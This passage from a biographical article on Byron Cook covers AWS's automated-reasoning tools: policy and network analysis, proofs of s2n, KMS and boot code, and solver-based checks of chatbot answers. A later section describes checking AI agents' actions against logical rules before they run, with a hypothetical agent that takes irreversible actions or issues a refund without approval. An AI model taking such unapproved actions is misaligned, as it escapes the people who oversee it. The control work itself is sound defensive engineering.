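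If the solvers time out, the service treats the bucket as public and blocks access. This protects secrecy but can lock out legitimate users who have changed nothing. Amazon's engineers gave the example of a smart lock whose owner could not get into the house. The risk of lockouts became a practical problem when they tried to replace CVC4 with its successor, cvc5. An early version of cvc5 solved some questions that CVC4 could not, but timed out on others that CVC4 had solved. The engineers kept CVC4 and ran a later version of cvc5 alongside it.

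### Tiros and network reachability

Sean McLaughlin presented Tiros at the 2016 demonstration day as a tool that "answers questions about your network". A typical question is whether anyone on the internet can log in to a company's database server. Tiros answers this without sending any traffic. It combines a logical description of how AWS networking works with a snapshot of the customer's settings, then uses a solver to check whether any route exists. Testers usually send traffic to investigate such questions, but this cannot cover every route through a large network.

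In *Reachability Analysis for AWS-based Networks*, Backes, Bayless, McLaughlin, Cook and colleagues compared solvers on 10,000 network snapshots from December 2018. The median time was 1.4 seconds with MonoSAT, an SMT solver, and 5.1 seconds with Soufflé, which derives facts from rules. On artificial networks of 100,000 machines, MonoSAT usually finished and Soufflé never did. But on one network of 10,000 machines with a vast number of possible routes, MonoSAT took almost an hour and Soufflé took 81 seconds.

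Tiros first reached customers through Amazon Inspector, a security assessment service, and AWS also used it to produce evidence for payment-card audits. The hedge fund Bridgewater Associates used Tiros to check new network designs before deployment and has discussed this publicly. Tiros now also powers VPC Reachability Analyzer, which customers use to find out whether one part of a network can reach another and, if not, which component blocks the way.

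### Proofs of Amazon's own code

Besides the policies and networks that customers configure, the group set out to prove facts about the software that Amazon itself runs. Each of these proofs depends on its own assumptions.

s2n is Amazon's implementation of TLS, the protocol that protects most web traffic. Amazon worked with the verification company Galois to prove that parts of s2n, including its HMAC code, match their specifications. HMAC lets a recipient check that nobody has altered a message. The proof connected the C code to an earlier result by academic researchers that HMAC's output looks random to anyone without the key. Galois' *Proving Amazon's s2n correct* describes reducing 103 lines of HMAC code to three lines of specification.

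The proof assumed that the underlying hash functions were correct and covered only some of the message sizes that TLS permits. A separate proof showed that s2n exchanges its opening messages in an order that the TLS standard allows, assuming that the standard is secure. This work exposed a missing case in the code that controls the order, which the developers fixed.

The proofs ran again whenever developers changed the code. Between November 2016 and the published account in 2018, they ran 956 times, and the team had to update them by hand only three times. The proofs did not cover timing. In 2016 the cryptographers Albrecht and Paterson published an attack on s2n that exploited small differences in how long it took to process messages, and Amazon used other tools to verify s2n's defence.

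**Key management.** AWS Key Management Service (KMS) stores the keys customers use to encrypt their data. *A Machine-Checked Proof of Security for AWS Key Management Service* (Almeida, Barbosa and colleagues, 2019) analyzes the protocol that protects the service's top-level keys. It proves that an attacker inside Amazon who could add machines and alter messages could do little more than make the system stop responding. Ernie Cohen, Matthew Campagna and Serdar Tasiran of AWS were co-authors, and most of the others were academics.

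The proof puts a limit on the attacker's chance of success. The limit is the sum of the chances of breaking the signatures, encryption and hash functions that the protocol uses, and it grows with the number of operators, security devices and keys. The proof assumes that every group of operators large enough to approve a change includes at least one honest person. It covers the protocol but not the roughly 16,500 lines of Java that implement it. For that code, AWS relied on tests and an automatic check that no top-level key leaves the system unencrypted.

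**Boot code.** In *Model checking boot code from AWS data centers*, Cook, Khazem and colleagues (2020) proved that the first code to run on a server is memory safe, meaning that it never reads or writes outside the memory it is allowed to use. They assumed that a hardware device could return any value unless they had described it more precisely. Most of the loops run over arrays of known size, so the tool could write out every repetition and prove that there were no more. This made it easy to prove termination, which had been the hard part of Cook's earlier work.

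According to a UK research assessment entry, *Model Checking Boot Code from AWS Data Centers*, this code is on more than 300,000 servers, and nobody can force them to start in a state modified by an attacker. The second claim goes further than the proof, because memory-safe code can still have a wrong setting or a logic flaw.

AWS developers later wrote such proofs themselves. Tuttle's *Model Checking Memory Safety of Industrial Code* reports more than 800 proofs by over 20 developers, with up to 6,000 checks a day. Chong, Cook and colleagues (2020) published the proofs from *Code-Level Model Checking in the Software Development Workflow* on GitHub.

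AWS's authorization engine decides whether to grant each request, about a billion times a second. *Formally Verified Cloud-Scale Authorization* describes four years of work on a replacement engine written in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in prover. Dafny's creator, Rustan Leino, leads efforts to apply program proof at AWS.

Customers already depended on the old engine, so the new one had to behave exactly like it. The team wrote specifications and proofs for the new engine and also tested it against quadrillions of real authorizations (a quadrillion is about twelve days of traffic). AWS deployed the engine in 2024 without incident and reports a 65 per cent improvement in performance.

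Amazon Science also says the group has proved the correctness of the Nitro Isolation Engine, which keeps customers' virtual machines apart, but its retrospective does not state the proof's assumptions.

### A billion solver calls a day

In 2018 AWS services called Zelkova between a few million and tens of millions of times a day. By 2022 Zelkova's policy checks generated a billion solver queries a day, up from about a thousand five years earlier. In early 2026 Amazon Science's *How academic collaboration delivers real-world security to Amazon customers* gave a similar figure for cvc5 alone, about one billion a day.

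A talk by Cook contributed to the growth of the solver cvc5. At Oxford in July 2018, he described how Amazon used cvc5's predecessors. Clark Barrett, a Stanford professor who had worked on those solvers for almost twenty years, was in the audience and had not known of this use. Amazon later funded Barrett's laboratory, and he worked with Robert Jones of AWS on cvc5.

These totals show that the solvers are fast and reliable enough for routine use, but they don't measure how many mistakes the tools prevented. They also overstate the number of distinct queries, since Zelkova sends each query to several solvers, Access Analyzer may run many queries on one policy, and some services recheck unchanged policies on a schedule.

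Amazon's other measures of benefit are also hard to interpret. Its security team found 45 per cent more problems before launch in 2017 than in 2016, as its use of formal verification grew. But the number of services and features it reviewed rose by 41 per cent, which could account for most of the increase.

The usage figures, the performance gains and the counts of problems found all come from Amazon. The evidence for the methods is broader, because academics and contractors worked on several of the proofs and some of the code is public. *How Stedi Uses Automated Reasoning for Access Control Policy Verification* (Jeon, Conijn and Tcholakov, 2023) also describes a checker for AWS policies that Stedi, a payments and data company, built for itself on Z3. This work supports the idea of checking policies with a solver, but it does not test Zelkova itself.

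### Royal Academy of Engineering fellowship

In 2019 the Royal Academy of Engineering elected Cook a fellow, one of seven new fellows in computing that year. Its citation credits him with more than twenty years of work to bring formal verification "from academic hypothesis to mechanised industrial reality". In *Professor Byron Cook FREng*, the Academy lists his research, his tools, the teams he led and the connections he helped build between others in the field, and says that his group at Amazon is leading the field "to even greater success".

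Cook told AWS that the description was "perhaps true" but that the field was "very far from done". He said automated reasoning was not yet an industrial standard because the available tools were either difficult to use or weak.

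## Applying automated reasoning to language models and AI agents

Cook told Software Engineering Daily that the shortage of people who could state questions in logic had been a bigger problem for automated reasoning than the speed of the tools. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can now do much of the translation from ordinary language into logic. Logic might also help correct the models' tendency to hallucinate, or produce plausible statements that are false.

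Neurosymbolic AI combines neural networks, such as language models, with logical tools, such as theorem provers. Cook described two common approaches. Developers can use a theorem prover to generate true and false theorems as training data for a model, or they can run a logical tool on the model's output. His main product for language models, Automated Reasoning checks, uses the second approach.

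### From prototype to product

*The Hallucination Slayer* (Pavlus, 2025), a profile of Cook in Fast Company, traces the product to AWS's finance clients, who had come to expect mathematical guarantees about security and wanted similar assurance about generative AI. Cook built a prototype in summer 2023 with Nadia Labai, an AWS scientist, and other colleagues. Labai said that senior leaders "went nuts for it". The full text of the profile is also available as Kognitos' *How Amazon fights AI hallucinations with formal reasoning*.

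AWS previewed the checks in December 2024 and released them in summer 2025 as part of Bedrock Guardrails, a set of controls for AI applications that run on its cloud. The accounting firm PwC was one of the first customers. When AWS announced the preview, it suggested using the checks on chatbot answers about personnel policies, product information and working procedures.

### Checking an answer about leave

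Suppose a company gives parental leave to employees who have worked there for at least 12 months and work at least 20 hours a week, and to nobody else. A language model translates the policy into a rule:

leave ↔ (months ≥ 12 ∧ hours ≥ 20)

The symbol ↔ means that the two sides are both true or both false. When a chatbot answers an employee's question, language models translate the answer into premises (the facts it relies on) and a conclusion. In this example, the conclusion is always that the employee can take leave.

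| Chatbot's answer | Premises | Result |
|---|---|---|
| You have worked here for two years, 30 hours a week, so you can take leave | months = 24, hours = 30 | Valid |
| You have worked here for six months, so you can take leave | months = 6 | Invalid |
| You have worked here for two years, so you can take leave | months = 24 | Undetermined |

An SMT solver looks for a case in which the rule and the premises are true but the conclusion is false. If no such case exists, the answer is valid. The solver also looks for a case in which all three are true, and if none exists, the answer is invalid. Both cases exist for the last answer in the table, because an employee who works 30 hours a week qualifies and one who works 10 does not. The service returns both cases, and the chatbot can use them to add the missing condition about hours.

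The solver first checks that the premises do not contradict the policy. Any conclusion follows from a contradiction, so without this check an answer with impossible premises would count as valid.

*A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, by An, Bayless, Cook, Labai and others, is Amazon's technical account of the service, first posted in November 2025. It includes a harder example, in which a senior asks whether $35.40 is enough for a low-season park ticket and a chatbot wrongly answers "no". The ticket costs $35.75 with the senior discount and tax, but the park also sells credit at 60 cents per dollar. Using credit reduces the discount but still lowers the total to about $35.34. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4.1 both judged the "no" correct, while the solver found the cheaper way to pay.

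### What the 99 per cent figure measures

Amazon advertised the checks as delivering "up to 99% verification accuracy". The figure probably refers to a measure that An and colleagues call soundness:

soundness = 1 − (wrong approvals ÷ all decisions)

They tested the service on an extended version of ConditionalQA, a set of questions about documents in which many answers hold only under certain conditions. To create wrong answers, they removed conditions, reversed claims or merged contradictory conditions. The final set had 377 correct answers and 186 others, including 14 for questions that could not be answered from the documents. They ran every item three times, for a total of 1,689 decisions.

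The service wrongly approved an answer 10 times, so its soundness was 99.4 per cent. But it failed to confirm the answer in 962 of its 1,131 decisions about correct answers, or 85 per cent. Its accuracy in the usual sense, the share of all decisions that were right, was 42.4 per cent.

| Method | Wrong approvals | Soundness | Correct answers confirmed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated Reasoning checks | 10 | 99.4% | 14.9% | 42.4% |
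| The same, with one translation instead of three | 27 | 98.4% | 28.0% | 50.2% |
| Three language model judges, all agreeing | 30 | 98.2% | 32.4% | 52.9% |
| SelfCheckGPT, which compares a model's repeated answers | 118 | 93.0% | 86.3% | 83.8% |
| LINC, an earlier neurosymbolic system | 1 | 99.9% | 6.6% | 37.4% |

Soundness is a generous measure: a tool that approved nothing would score 100 per cent, and one that approved everything would still score 67 per cent, because two-thirds of the decisions concerned correct answers. An and colleagues acknowledge that a tool can raise its score by withholding approval. They chose the measure because companies that run chatbots want to know how likely any given request is to receive a wrong approval. Someone who sees an approval wants to know how often approvals are wrong. In this test, 10 of 179 approvals were wrong, or about 1 in 18.

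They also argue that, in regulated industries, approving a wrong answer does far more harm than failing to confirm a right one. A company can send an unconfirmed answer to an employee or have the chatbot revise it. That trade-off is reasonable for a bank, but most of the correct answers on this test would have needed one of those extra steps.

The main test may have been harder than normal use because nobody had reviewed the automatic translations of the documents. In a separate trial on Ryanair's refund policy, An and colleagues spent several hours correcting the translation. Wrong approvals then fell from two to none, and the share of correct answers that were confirmed rose from 25 to 45.5 per cent. That trial had only 62 test items, and the team had held back only about a third of them while making the corrections. The main test may also have been too easy in some ways, because mechanically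 altered answers may not resemble the mistakes chatbots make.

Feedback from the checks also helps chatbots to revise their answers. On policies from six businesses, the share of answers that the service classified as valid rose from 9 to 46 per cent after three rounds of revision. The service assessed revisions made in response to its own feedback, so the rise does not show how many of the new answers were correct. Each check takes 5 to 15 seconds on average, mainly because it needs several calls to language models.

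### From ordinary language to logic

A proof covers the translated rule, which may differ from the original text. Suppose the leave policy had said only that employees with 12 months' service who work 20 hours a week "can take leave". Read literally, this does not rule out leave for anyone else, so the answer about the employee with six months' service would be undetermined. If the company meant that nobody else qualifies, the answer would be invalid. The solver would correctly return either result, depending on which reading had been translated.

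Cook's reply is to have language models produce several translations and use a theorem prover to check whether they are equivalent. He said that each further agreement adds confidence. The system can also use the structure of the formula to find corner cases and describe them in ordinary language. Someone who does not know logic can then look at a specific case, such as an employee with exactly 12 months' service, and say whether the result is the intended one.

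The table above supports the first part of this reply, since requiring three translations to agree cut wrong approvals from 27 to 10, though it also nearly halved the share of correct answers confirmed. But the models can all make the same mistake, and the service uses this method only for the chatbot's answers. For the policy itself, it relies on automatic tests and human review, which AWS makes optional. In Amazon's own test, a 274-page document produced 1,467 rules, and *LLMs + Security = Trouble* (2026) warns that experts will find policies of this size increasingly difficult to check and maintain.

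In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026) tried a related method on two Texas legal codes. They had a language model translate each rule into logic, back into English and into logic again, then checked whether the two formulas were equivalent. By an automatic measure of meaning, rules that failed the check had drifted from their original meaning 1.4 to 2.5 times as much as rules that passed. Agreement between the formulas is useful evidence of a faithful translation, but not proof.

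*Safe Autoformalization*, by Acar and Goldweber at AWS (2026), aims for a translation that errs in a known direction. In the leave example, "at least 24 months and 20 hours" is a sufficient condition, since everyone who meets it qualifies. "At least 12 months" is a necessary condition, since everyone who qualifies meets it. Even without an exact translation, a company could safely grant leave to anyone who meets the first condition and refuse anyone who fails the second. Acar and Goldweber checked their proofs with the theorem prover Lean, but they still need a language model to compare a formula with the original text. The guarantee holds only if the model never accepts a false comparison.

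Sometimes the original text is itself ambiguous. Under Ryanair's policy, passengers may be eligible for a refund when a flight is delayed by at least five hours, but An and colleagues could not tell whether this includes passengers who took the flight anyway. In All Things Distributed's *A chat with Byron Cook on automated reasoning and trust in AI*, Cook named disagreement over rules as one of the field's biggest challenges, along with translation. He said that Amazon's own engineers had struggled to agree on the details of AWS's access policies and virtual networks. He also sees a benefit in the checks, because companies often discover mistakes in their policies when they formalise them.

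Chan, Gaizauskas and Zhao (2026) raise a more basic objection in *Logical Soundness is not a Reliable Criterion for Neurosymbolic Fact-Checking with LLMs*. They argue that a conclusion can follow from true premises and still mislead, because people routinely infer more than a sentence states. For example, if employees may take up to 12 weeks of leave, it follows that they may take six, but an employee who reads "you may take six weeks" will probably conclude that six is the limit. Better translation would not solve this problem, because the answer is logically valid. Chan and colleagues propose supplementing logical checking by using language models to look for such misleading conclusions, since the models tend to draw the same inferences as people.

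### Checking what agents do

An AI agent is a language model with access to tools, so it can send payments, change files or run programs. A hallucination can then lead to a harmful action. Cook's example in the profile was whether an agent would "launch rockets when we're not supposed to", by which he meant any irreversible action.

Cook told Software Engineering Daily that organisations control people partly through approvals and the threat of punishment, but that agents do not fear jail. Human review of everything would not solve the problem either, because a person responsible for a thousand agents writing code will miss things. He proposes that people state in ordinary language what the agents may do, and that language models help translate these rules into logic. A tool would then check each command or program before the agent runs it.

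Some of these rules concern the order of events. In one of Cook's examples, calls to two procedures must strictly alternate, as in the lock rule that SLAM checked in Windows drivers. A rule for an agent that handles refunds might require a manager's approval before every refund and let each approval cover only one refund. If the agent gets one approval and issues two refunds, the second breaks the rule even if it is identical to the first, so the checker has to track whether there is an unused approval. Cook suggests writing such rules in temporal logic, which extends ordinary logic with terms such as "always", "eventually" and "until".

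Blocking actions can enforce a safety property, such as "no refund without approval", but not a liveness property, such as "every approved refund is eventually paid", because stopping an agent does not make it finish its work. Cook therefore also proposes reasoning in advance about how the agents will behave together. This is closer to the problem he worked on with Terminator and, in general, much harder than checking one action at a time.

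Writing the rules in logic also lets a company replay its agents' past actions after changing a rule, to find out which actions the new version would have blocked. A solver can produce examples of what a proposed rule would allow, so that a committee can discuss them before any agent runs.

AWS previewed a product of this kind, Policy in AgentCore, in December 2025. AgentCore is AWS's service for running agents, which reach their tools through a gateway. According to AWS, Policy intercepts every request through the gateway and checks it against the customer's rules before letting the agent use a tool. The rules are written in Cedar, which AWS designed so that people could read it and automated reasoning tools could analyse it.

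Some of the ideas came from a demonstration that Cook called a "concept car". It turned written safety rules into a diagram, backed by proofs, of what an agent could and could not do, and it had a button that tried to fix any problem it found. The finished product can stop only requests that go through the gateway, and its rules depend on the information available at that moment. For example, a rule can cap the size of a refund, but it cannot detect that a customer is lying unless another system supplies the evidence. AWS has also released Dogwood, an open-source language for rules about sequences of actions, such as requiring one step before another.

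Cook also proposed checking where an agent's information comes from. AWS's security team already analyses whole services to trace where data can flow, which helps it confirm that all stored data is encrypted and that no service logs passwords or other credentials. He suggested that companies could use the same kind of analysis on software that connects agents to databases, for instance to ensure that one patient's records never contribute to an answer for another.

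### Cook's expectations and the limits he accepts

Cook expects the combination of AI coding tools and formal proof to "completely change how code is written". His group once depended on a few specialists who operated theorem provers by hand. Those specialists now have language models search for proofs in thousands of parallel runs. The models can make many mistakes without harm because the theorem prover rejects any invalid proof. Cook put the productivity gain at a thousandfold but gave no measurements. AWS has released Strata, an open-source tool that converts programs in languages such as Python, Java and Rust into a form that people can reason about in Lean.

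He also hopes automated reasoning will help people use laws, building codes and insurance policies, which he said in the profile are so complicated that mainly rich people can take advantage of them. A chatbot with reliable checks could tell someone in an hour where they may build a home for an elderly relative, or how to get an insurer to pay for medicine. Cook argues that lack of trust often stops organisations from using AI for such work, and that only neurosymbolic AI can provide that trust. He has a commercial interest in this argument, since his employer sells the tools. In a commentary for Fortune, Cook (2025) advised companies to invest in automated reasoning now so that they could expand their use of AI safely.

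Cook is more modest about general intelligence. He thinks a system hard to distinguish from a person would probably need both logic and neural networks, but he calls himself an "armchair cognitive scientist" and cautions against giving his opinion much weight.

Cook also accepts that proof search will always be difficult to scale. He told All Things Distributed that the problem is as hard as SAT "if you're lucky" and otherwise undecidable. Spreading the search over many computers and using suggestions from language models both help, but neither removes the difficulty.

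The method also suits only some questions. Cook has in mind those with right or wrong answers, such as whether a two-family building needs sprinklers or whether a payment violates a company's tax strategy. He finds it harder to imagine using logic to decide whether a poem is good or a remark is offensive. He thinks there may be useful work between these two kinds of question, where an argument in ordinary language rests on a formal subject such as chemistry, but he expects the results to be more statistical.

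### DARPA and current positions

In 2026 Cook still held his posts at Amazon, UCL and DARPA. When Software Engineering Daily asked how he managed all three, he replied that they were "cognitively, the same job" and compared moving between them to switching between Spanish and Portuguese. In each post, he looks for something important that other people consider impossible, then tries to reduce the risk of attempting it. He brings together researchers from universities and start-ups to build a prototype, and writes a report or presentation that gives the institution's leaders a reason to support the work.
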